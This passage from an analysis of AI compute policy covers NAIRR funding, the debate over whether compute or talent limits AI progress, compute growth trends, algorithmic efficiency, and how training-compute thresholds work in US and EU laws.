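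Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* notes that the pilot was originally due to end in January 2026. NAIRR continued even though President Trump revoked the order behind the pilot on his first day back in office and NSF cancelled many research grants from April 2025, including some for work on AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an operations centre for NAIRR. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run one with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, under an award of $35 million over five years.

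### What $35 million buys

This $35 million will pay for the new centre to build the website, coordinate the suppliers, and train and support users. NSF's terms explicitly exclude buying or operating the computers that researchers use, so the sum is not comparable with the $2.6 billion that the task force requested for NAIRR as a whole. The closest match in the 2023 plan is the $370 million for the organization running the service. The centre gets $7 million a year, about a ninth of the task force's annual estimate for that job, though NSF is still paying other teams to run parts of the pilot.

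The $35 million includes no equivalent of the $2.25 billion for resources. NAIRR relies instead on computers that federal agencies fund through other programmes and on whatever companies choose to donate. The $35 million excludes the value of these resources, so the government is spending more on computing for researchers than that figure suggests. But NAIRR has no dedicated budget for replacing its equipment every two years, which was how the task force planned to keep up with industry.

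For comparison, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on about 32,000 H100s gives a rough idea of what one frontier training run costs. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour:

32,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $138 million

| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Task force request, resources | $2.25 billion over six years | Computing, data, software and training |
| Task force request, operations | $370 million over six years | Website, coordination and user support |
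| Pilot | $30 million, plus donations | Early access to existing systems |
| Operations centre | $35 million over five years | Website, coordination and user support |
| One run of 10^26 FLOP | About $138 million | Chip rental for 90 days |

The operations centre's whole five-year award would cover about a quarter of that run, if NSF let it spend the money on chips. Even the full annual resource budget of $375 million would have paid for fewer than three such runs, with nothing left for other users. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, and developers' largest runs in 2026 may well be bigger. NAIRR was therefore never going to let universities keep pace with the leading companies, but it could give many more people enough compute to examine existing models, train small ones and use AI in other sciences. The pilot has begun to do that.

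Whether NAIRR grows depends on Congress. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), introduced in April by two Republican and two Democratic senators, would write NAIRR into law and make NSF responsible for it, but does not specify an amount of funding. NSF could charge fees as long as it kept a free tier, whose size would depend partly on "available funds". The bill would exclude people who work for certain foreign governments, but it would not require extra review of large training jobs. It would encourage researchers to release software they develop with NAIRR's help as open source, but does not specify whether that includes model weights.

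## Is computing power what limits AI progress?

Export controls, checks on cloud customers and NAIRR are all based on the assumption that the supply of compute has a large effect on AI progress. Some of the first researchers to question this worked at CSET, which had developed much of the case for chip controls. In *AI and Compute*, which shares its title with OpenAI's 2018 analysis, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that developers would soon be unable to keep increasing training compute at the rate OpenAI had found, and that progress would then depend more on people and ideas.

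### A trend that could not continue

Lohn and Musser thought that training compute had more or less kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had reported, until GPT-3. They measured it in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64×10^19 FLOP, or what one H100 could do in a day at its nominal speed. At Google's cloud prices, it cost about $450, even if the chips always ran at full speed. If the trend had continued, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed about a million petaFLOPS-days and cost about $450 million.

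The rest is doubling. With US GDP at a projected $26 trillion or so:

$26 trillion ÷ $450 million ≈ 58,000 ≈ 2^15.8

15.8 doublings × 3.4 months ≈ 54 months

By this arithmetic, the cost of training one model would pass the cost of finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023 and the annual output of the US economy by about June 2026, the date that Lohn and Musser gave. Even if the compute available for a dollar doubled every two years, faster than the recent rate, the 2026 date would move only to May 2027.

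Chips would also run short. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips a year went into data centres, a figure they said was probably too high. Even at that figure, by the end of 2025 a single model that followed the trend would have needed every chip in cloud data centres for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed the shortage by a year.

Their third concern was the engineering needed to split a model among many chips. Each copy of Megatron-Turing, a language model with 530 billion weights, occupied 280 GPUs, with its layers divided among 35 servers and each layer split among a server's eight GPUs. Chips that share a model have to wait for one another's results, and Lohn and Musser wrote that these delays were arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

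In the 2022 CSET report "AI and Compute," Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser suspected that growth in training compute had already begun to slow, since GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days when the trend predicted 20,000. They advised governments to compete for skilled researchers, through education and visas, instead of simply trying to outspend rivals on compute.

### What researchers said they lacked

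CSET next asked AI researchers what was limiting their work. It compiled a list of 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and another of 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. Most of the survey took place in June and July 2022, before ChatGPT was released. CSET received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. If it contacted everyone on both lists, fewer than 2 per cent responded to the survey. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked in academia and 29 per cent in industry.

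CSET published the results in April 2023. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, later presented the same survey at an AI conference, so the two publications are not independent evidence. The main figures, in per cent of respondents, were:

| | Very or extremely important to their most significant project | First priority if their budget doubled | Strongly agreed it drove AI progress in the past decade | Strongly agreed it would in the next decade |
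|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 90 | 52 | 32 | 35 |
| Compute | 52 | About 20 | 59 | 40 |
| Data | 51 | About 20 | 47 | 44 |

For talent, the last two columns refer to having more researchers in the field. The largest rise was for better algorithms, which 31 per cent strongly agreed had driven past progress and 53 per cent expected to drive future progress.

Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. 43 per cent said they had never rejected a project in the previous two years because they had too little compute. But 76 per cent said they had at least sometimes revised one for that reason, so the shortage affected even many people who did not rank compute as their main constraint.

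Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry, which is surprising given the "compute divide" that Ahmed and Wahed described. Measuring in GPU-hours may hide some of the divide, because an hour on an old, slow GPU counts the same as an hour on the newest one. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that academics might be using worse chips.

The heaviest users of compute worried more about future shortages than other respondents, changed their plans more often because of them, and were more likely to want extra compute before anything else. Academics near the top of the range of compute use were the most worried group. Some of this may be self-selection, because people who choose topics that need many chips will want more of them.

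Musser concluded in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (The Hill, 2023) that export controls and public computing might achieve less than their supporters assumed. He thought it would be a missed opportunity to buy a lot of hardware for NAIRR so that academics could repeat industry's work on language models. He preferred to support neglected subjects, including AI safety, and to admit more skilled immigrants. He also objected to the familiar graphs of rapidly growing training compute, because about three-quarters of the latest 25 models in the database used for most of these graphs were language models, while a far smaller share of AI researchers worked on language.

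### A few unusual developers

Musser described the big language models as "important but anomalous". People who wanted oversight of frontier developers could accept that description and keep their argument, because the anomalous models were the ones they wanted overseen. Heim guessed that probably fewer than 30 organizations were ordering chips on a large scale in 2023. The views of several hundred researchers, mostly at universities, are weak evidence of what limits those organizations.

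The survey's highest category was more than 500,000 GPU-hours on one project. So few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the category below when they compared how worried people were. On H100s at 40 per cent of nominal speed, GPT-4 would have taken:

2×10^25 FLOP ÷ (4×10^14 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 14 million GPU-hours

That is 28 times the lower limit of the highest category. Gelles and colleagues themselves wrote that compute was limiting progress towards more general models, and that this affected a small minority of researchers.

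The question about a doubled budget also does not measure what a regulator needs to know. A laboratory that would spend its next million dollars on staff may still be unable to train its model without 10,000 chips. For a compute threshold to work, chips only have to be necessary, even if something else a developer needs is scarcer.

CSET's survey is much better evidence about NAIRR, which was meant to serve the whole field. It also weakens any claim that restricting chips would slow all of a country's AI research equally. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute with oil and steel but acknowledges that some people see it as just one input among many, which was about right for most of the survey's respondents.

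### How fast training compute grew

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022), published a month after Lohn and Musser's paper, suggested that the trend their paper started from was too steep. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time was based on 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123, going back to 1952, and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010.

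Sevilla and colleagues also noticed that from late 2015 a few companies had begun to train models with roughly 100 times as much compute as the rest. The first was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. A line drawn from ordinary models in 2012 to these larger models in 2018 is steeper than the trend within either group. Among the larger models alone, compute doubled only about every ten months. That estimate used just 16 models, and Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the two groups were really distinct.

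Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

| Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample of large training runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Ordinary models, Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
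| Largest models, Sevilla and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| Frontier language models, Epoch AI | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

So whether growth slowed down depends on what it is compared with. It was less than half as fast as the trend that Lohn and Musser extrapolated, but about twice as fast as the best estimate for the largest models in early 2022.

The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Its successor Grok 4, released that July, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, the most of any known training run on Epoch AI's list of findings. Lohn and Musser's trend would have reached a million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021 and then doubled for another 42 months:

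8.64×10^25 FLOP × 2^(42 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 4.5×10^29 FLOP

Grok 4 was about 900 times smaller than that.

The latest part of the record is the least certain because Epoch has had limited data on closed models since early 2025, so someone may well have done a larger training run than Grok 4's. Figures for whole companies are easier to find and also show rapid growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

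Like Lohn and Musser, Epoch AI expected a slowdown. Its *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (January 2023) found that the cost of training large models had been growing by a factor of only about 1.6 a year. Extending that trend gave a cost of $80 million by the start of 2030, with a range from $6 million to $700 million. Epoch noted that this fitted CSET's prediction. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, which had cost about $50 million to train, according to the estimate Egan and Heim used. Epoch now finds that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year.

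CSET held to its view for longer. Its announcement of a talk by Musser in May 2023 still described growth in the largest models' compute as slowing. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a later paper, repeated that growth had slowed but described larger models as still a viable route to progress.

### What Lohn and Musser got wrong

Their central calculation, that a cost doubling every few months soon becomes impossible to pay, was right, and no one has spent anything close to US GDP on a model. They expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, and it did. But they wrongly expected developers to then rely less on ever more compute. The leading companies instead kept buying it about as fast as they could.

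Lohn and Musser came close to anticipating GPT-4. They supposed it would be 100 times the size of GPT-3 and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days (about 3.9×10^25 FLOP) and cost some $200 million. But they thought OpenAI had turned its attention to products built on GPT-3, such as its programming assistant Codex. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later, after using about half as much compute as they had calculated.

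Lohn and Musser also judged what developers would pay by comparing training runs with publicly funded science, such as the search for the Higgs boson and the Apollo programme. Unlike AI developers, those projects had no paying customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. The same analysis puts worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3 per cent of US GDP. Apollo took 2.2 per cent at its peak, by Lohn and Musser's figures. The comparison is loose, since the $1 trillion pays for a whole industry and much of it serves customers, but investors had far more money for compute than the paper assumed.

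The warning about chip supply was too pessimistic for similar reasons. Manufacturers responded to demand, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Delays in moving data between chips also did not stop developers from running more chips in parallel, which has been one of the main sources of growth in training compute, along with better chips and longer runs.

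The basic objection still applies to the slower trend, but with later dates. If training cost $50 million in March 2023 and the cost grows 3.5-fold each year, it will pass $30 trillion, roughly today's US GDP, in late 2033. According to Fortune (2024), Heim warned in 2023 that the hardware for one frontier model could in theory come to cost more than GDP.

Other limits, such as training time and electricity, may come sooner. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because newer chips and methods overtake them. Frontier developers are on course to reach that length around 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 could need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, and that power will be the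 main constraint.

The leading companies have also increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the total and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's supply triples. Their share then rises by a third each year and reaches about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply. Epoch concludes that the growth of compute cannot last unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Lohn and Musser had made much the same argument four years earlier, when far less money was involved.

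### Talent or chips at the leading laboratories

A large bill for chips does not prove that they are the scarcest input, but the bills are striking. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* looked at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI used press reports of $4.1 billion for training and research, and a reported profit margin that implied $2.7 billion for inference, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion:

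($4.1 billion + $2.7 billion) ÷ $9.7 billion ≈ 70 per cent

The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Prices and companies' behaviour are better evidence of scarcity. By May 2026, the price of an hour on a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year, even though chips normally get cheaper for the same performance. In Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), a source familiar with the matter says Anthropic schedules its training around customers' busiest hours to save money. Anthropic also agreed to rent a whole data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year, which it would not do if it had chips to spare.

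Skilled researchers are scarce too. In 2025, Meta tried to recruit some of them with enormous pay packages and a promise of "industry-leading levels of compute". The forum post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* predicts shortages of particular skills but no hard limit on hiring by frontier companies before 2033.

A laboratory with many chips can also get disappointing results if it lacks the right people. Grok 4 had more training data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. Laboratories run many experiments to find such improvements, and these experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Good researchers choose better experiments but need chips to run them, so more chips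 make good researchers more valuable, and vice versa.

On balance, chips are the tighter limit at the leading laboratories in late 2026. That does not mean that every training run is as large as the available hardware allows. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In 90 days at 40 per cent of nominal speed, it could do:

1.5 million chips × 4×10^14 FLOP/s × 7.78×10^6 seconds ≈ 4.7×10^27 FLOP

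This is about nine times as much as Grok 4 took. Developers split their chips between training, experiments and serving customers. OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for inference in 2024, then divided it roughly equally in 2025. A laboratory short of chips for training could free some by serving fewer customers, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for new data centres.

In 2022, CSET asked researchers to choose between talent and compute. That choice has also become less clear, because AI models now do some of the work of programmers and researchers. A laboratory that cannot hire enough people can use chips for some of that work instead, which adds to the demand for chips. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month.

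## Does training compute identify the dangerous models?

Training compute is not necessarily a good measure of danger, even if chips are the tightest limit on the leading laboratories. A compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, can fail in two ways. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year. Some harmful models may also never need much compute.

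People who favoured thresholds knew this by 2023. Heim had told Wiblin and Harris that a model like GPT-4 might cost only $100,000 to train by about 2030, and he and Egan wanted the government to review their proposed threshold regularly. That November, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) devoted a paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, to the first problem and also acknowledged the second. An early version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, some 3,000 times less than GPT-3. Similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. The October 2023 executive order partly allowed for this by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

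### How quickly the same result gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how fast it improves from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a fixed result halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Suppose that a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Before anyone can match it with 10^25, the requirement has to fall tenfold:

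log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 halvings

3.32 halvings × 8 months ≈ 27 months

A threshold of 10^26 that just catches this model in December 2026 would miss an equally capable one trained in early 2029 with a tenth of the compute.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the newest comparison of such estimates, includes two that are close to the eight-month figure. The compute needed to reach a fixed result in image recognition halved every nine months. The price of running openly available language models at a fixed score on a hard science test fell 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8.

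Other recent estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's February 2026 article *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also led the eight-month study, guessed that the compute needed now falls about tenfold a year. His figure includes post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason. He gave an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". One problem is that a few odd models can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, or about 240 million-fold in a year.

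MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast developers reduce the compute needed for a capability already reached. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours strict limits on AI development.) A commenter on its forum version objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms. That is a good objection to using 60 as the pace of research at the best laboratories, but it matters less to a regulator trying to contain a capability that first appeared in a model trained inefficiently, because other developers will soon reproduce it with much less compute.

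| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, language models to 2023 | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from the price of running models | 3.2 times | 24 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess including post-training | 10 times | 12 months |
| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 60 times | 7 months |

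About threefold a year is the best-supported rate, and the true figure for today's models may well be higher, because the data behind it mostly leave out post-training. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. For a rough idea of the timing, take a single H100 running for a year at 40 per cent of its nominal speed:

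4×10^14 FLOP/s × 3.15×10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3×10^22 FLOP

10^26 ÷ 1.3×10^22 ≈ 7,900

A reduction of this size takes a little under eight years at a factor of 3.2 a year, and a little under four years at a factor of ten.

Those dates could easily be too early, because small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. Epoch AI describes an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3×10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the gain would be more than 20,000-fold, but that is a very long extrapolation because the experiments stopped at about 10^18. The same study accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence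 Explosion*. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

Better training data may explain much of the rest, and a developer with little compute can use better data too. Ho thought both explanations were partly right but neither fully accounted for the numbers.

### Who gets a new capability first

Pilz and colleagues treated cheaper chips and better algorithms together. In their model, a developer spends i dollars, which the hardware turns into a number of operations, f_h(i). The algorithms then turn those operations into performance, p:

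p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, both functions give more for the same input. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. In one of their examples, an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. The performance achievable on a fixed budget also rises, which they call the performance effect. Most worries about efficiency concern the access effect. Heim had already raised the performance effect in his reply to Wiblin, when he said that the leading developers benefit too.

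Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some dangerous skill. As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to train one first, then the company and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has moved on to skills that nobody else's models have. Pilz and colleagues concluded that overseeing the biggest spenders would address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should use the delay before a skill spreads to prepare defences.

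This argument depends on two assumptions, that everyone gets the same improvements and that people can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relaxed both. Leading companies keep their best methods secret and had been increasing their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. The lead narrows when a company publishes a model's weights or a spy steals them, because others then get the model's capabilities without paying to train it.

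The lead also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a big budget no longer produces a noticeably better one. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, smaller developers eventually match the leaders, who can then no longer rely on better models for defence. In biology the attacker may have the advantage anyway, because defenders with a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse one.

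The first developer to build a dangerous model may also not be the first to notice the danger. Pilz and colleagues wrote that developers might miss some skills in testing, which might become apparent only after the public, including malicious users, had access. Officials can use a compute threshold to identify which developer to question, but that developer may not know what its model can do.

### Two jobs for one number

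How a compute threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. A government looking for new dangers needs to watch the largest training runs, and this works even as algorithms improve, as long as the developers who spend the most still reach new capabilities first. It can raise the threshold as the frontier advances to avoid reviewing models whose risks it already understands. A government trying to contain a known danger has to lower the threshold each year, because training a model with the same dangerous capability takes less and less compute.

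Suppose that both governments start at 10^26 FLOP. The compute needed for a given capability falls 3.2-fold a year, while the training compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020. After four years:

containing the old danger: 10^26 ÷ 3.2^4 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

following the frontier: 10^26 × 5^4 ≈ 6×10^28 FLOP

The higher threshold would be about 60,000 times the lower one. The lower one would cover many ordinary companies and university projects, and officials would have to lower it again the next year. Pilz and colleagues therefore put more weight on preparing society for the spread of dangerous skills than on preventing it indefinitely, though they wanted governments to be able to restrict a few capabilities that strongly favour attackers.

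### How thresholds became law

Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP before any known model had reached it. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, used 10^25, which GPT-4 had already passed. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows these duties applying from August 2025, with enforcement a year later.

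SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at $100 million in training costs, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more compute, so the threshold measured in FLOP rises without anyone amending the law. This makes sense if the aim is to find new dangers, but it doesn't help contain old ones.

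Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York passed its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Only Illinois will require yearly audits by independent firms, starting in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law also has a threshold of $100 million in compute costs.

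| Law or order | Training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | No longer in force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

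A federal law could still override the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would block state laws on AI model development for three years while adopting many of the same safety duties.

None of the surviving thresholds changes automatically. The European Commission can revise the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, and France and Germany have pushed it to raise the threshold so that fewer of their own companies are covered (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 models will exceed the higher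 American threshold of 10^26 by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

### Hooker's case against thresholds

The best-known critique is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in July 2024, the same month as the AI Act. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for any fixed threshold to work. At the time, she led a research lab at Cohere, an AI company that develops multilingual models. She thought thresholds might penalise such models because each additional language takes more compute.

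She wrote that governments had not explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that no deployed model yet met the American threshold. Officials were therefore preparing for unknown future risks while models already in use caused harm. She also doubted that anyone could pick the right number, because researchers have a poor record of predicting when models will gain a particular skill.

Much of her evidence concerned small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best models with up to 13 billion weights improved from an average score of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

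These comparisons are weaker than they look, because Hooker compares models by size and the laws count operations. Meta trained its small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per weight per token:

Llama-3 8B: 6 × 8×10^9 × 1.5×10^13 ≈ 7×10^23 FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × 1.8×10^11 × 3.5×10^12 ≈ 4×10^24 FLOP

Falcon is more than 22 times as large as Llama but took only about five times as much compute to train. Llama still did better with less compute, which supports a weaker version of Hooker's point. Both models also used less than 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison does not show that a small model can outperform frontier models.

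Her objections to FLOP as a legal measure are stronger. Many large models send each question to only some of their parts, and the laws she examined did not make clear whether to count the training of every part. They also did not explain how to add up the compute when one developer publishes a model and another continues training it. Two models with the same total get the same legal treatment even if only one has had safety training. A developer could avoid the executive order's lower threshold for biology by keeping biological data below half of the training set. One biological model was already about six times over that threshold without appearing more dangerous than earlier ones.

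Under California's SB 53, the compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But governments depend on developers for the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical means of checking them in the jurisdictions it examined.

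Hooker proposed keeping thresholds but adjusting them each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models. She also proposed an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. The yearly adjustment would help a government follow the frontier, but a dangerous model would no longer be covered once enough bigger ones appeared.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds treat them as a first step in deciding which models a law should cover. LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's expert group that compute was an "excellent initial filter" and recommended combining it with tests of what the models can do. The California report argued similarly that laws in nearly every field use thresholds, and that a useful threshold has to be a compromise between what officials want to control and what they can measure.

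Compute is easier to measure than danger. Hooker herself noted that a FLOP count does not depend on the type of chip. Before training begins, when there is no model to test, developers already know roughly how much compute they will use. A filter based on compute also spares small companies the cost of proving that their models are harmless.

This defence accounts for harmless models that the filter catches, whose developers lose some time and money on tests, but not for dangerous models that it misses, which then go untested. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that in the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. This is only a partial remedy, because officials first have to learn about the model some other way.

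In SB 53, Californian legislators found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). From 2027, a state agency must report each year on whether the law's definitions still make sense.

### More computation after training

Since late 2024, developers have made models much better at hard problems by letting them compute longer before answering. These reasoning models write out many intermediate steps, and users can also request hundreds of attempts and keep the best. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times more training compute.

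A model does about two operations per weight for each token it writes. For a model with 100 billion weights, the difference between one short answer and 1,000 long attempts is:

one answer of 500 tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 500 = 10^14 FLOP

1,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens: 2 × 10^11 × 2×10^7 = 4×10^18 FLOP

The second approach takes 40,000 times as much computation but would still take a single H100 only about three hours at 40 per cent of its nominal speed. None of this computation counts towards a threshold on training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the EU law, the revoked American order nor Britain's voluntary guidance addressed inference. He suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in one that computes for longer before answering. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but more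 computation at inference can reduce the training needed for a given capability.

Large companies benefit most here too, because they can afford the most inference. But the first person to find a dangerous use may now be a customer with a big budget or someone who has downloaded the weights, and neither has to train a model. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control the use of models after training and found that 15 already had some basis in commercial products. He rated none of them adequate against a capable state running the model itself. A second person checked only seven of his ratings.

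Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between compute and capability in another way. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. California counts reinforcement learning compute towards its total, but even with that compute included, a threshold between the two models' totals would have caught the older, weaker model and missed the newer one. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger totals with GPT-6, so the drop may have been temporary.

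A compute threshold meant to contain a known danger fails most clearly with distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. The usual count of training compute includes the student's training but not the teacher's. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes New York's act as also covering distilled models, although law firms' summaries from July 2026 mention only compute and cost.

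Distillation weakens the case for thresholds much less when the danger is new. A student model can acquire its teacher's existing capabilities with little compute, but Epoch AI notes that distillation does not take a developer beyond the capabilities of its largest models. Somebody had to train the teacher first, probably with enough compute to attract attention. Chinese developers' use of American models as teachers is part of the dispute over chip controls, but there too the teacher came first, as Pilz and colleagues described.

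Even a perfect measure of capability would not identify every dangerous model, because the danger also depends on a model's safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, would fall below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A capable model with weak safeguards may be more useful to a criminal than a slightly better one that refuses to help.

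The Trump administration's executive order of June 2026 instead set up a voluntary scheme with no FLOP figure. The director of the National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of hacking ability, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Such tests could catch a small distilled model that every compute threshold misses. However, they cover only one kind of danger and cannot begin until someone has built the model.

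## Do chip restrictions slow a rival or speed up its independence?

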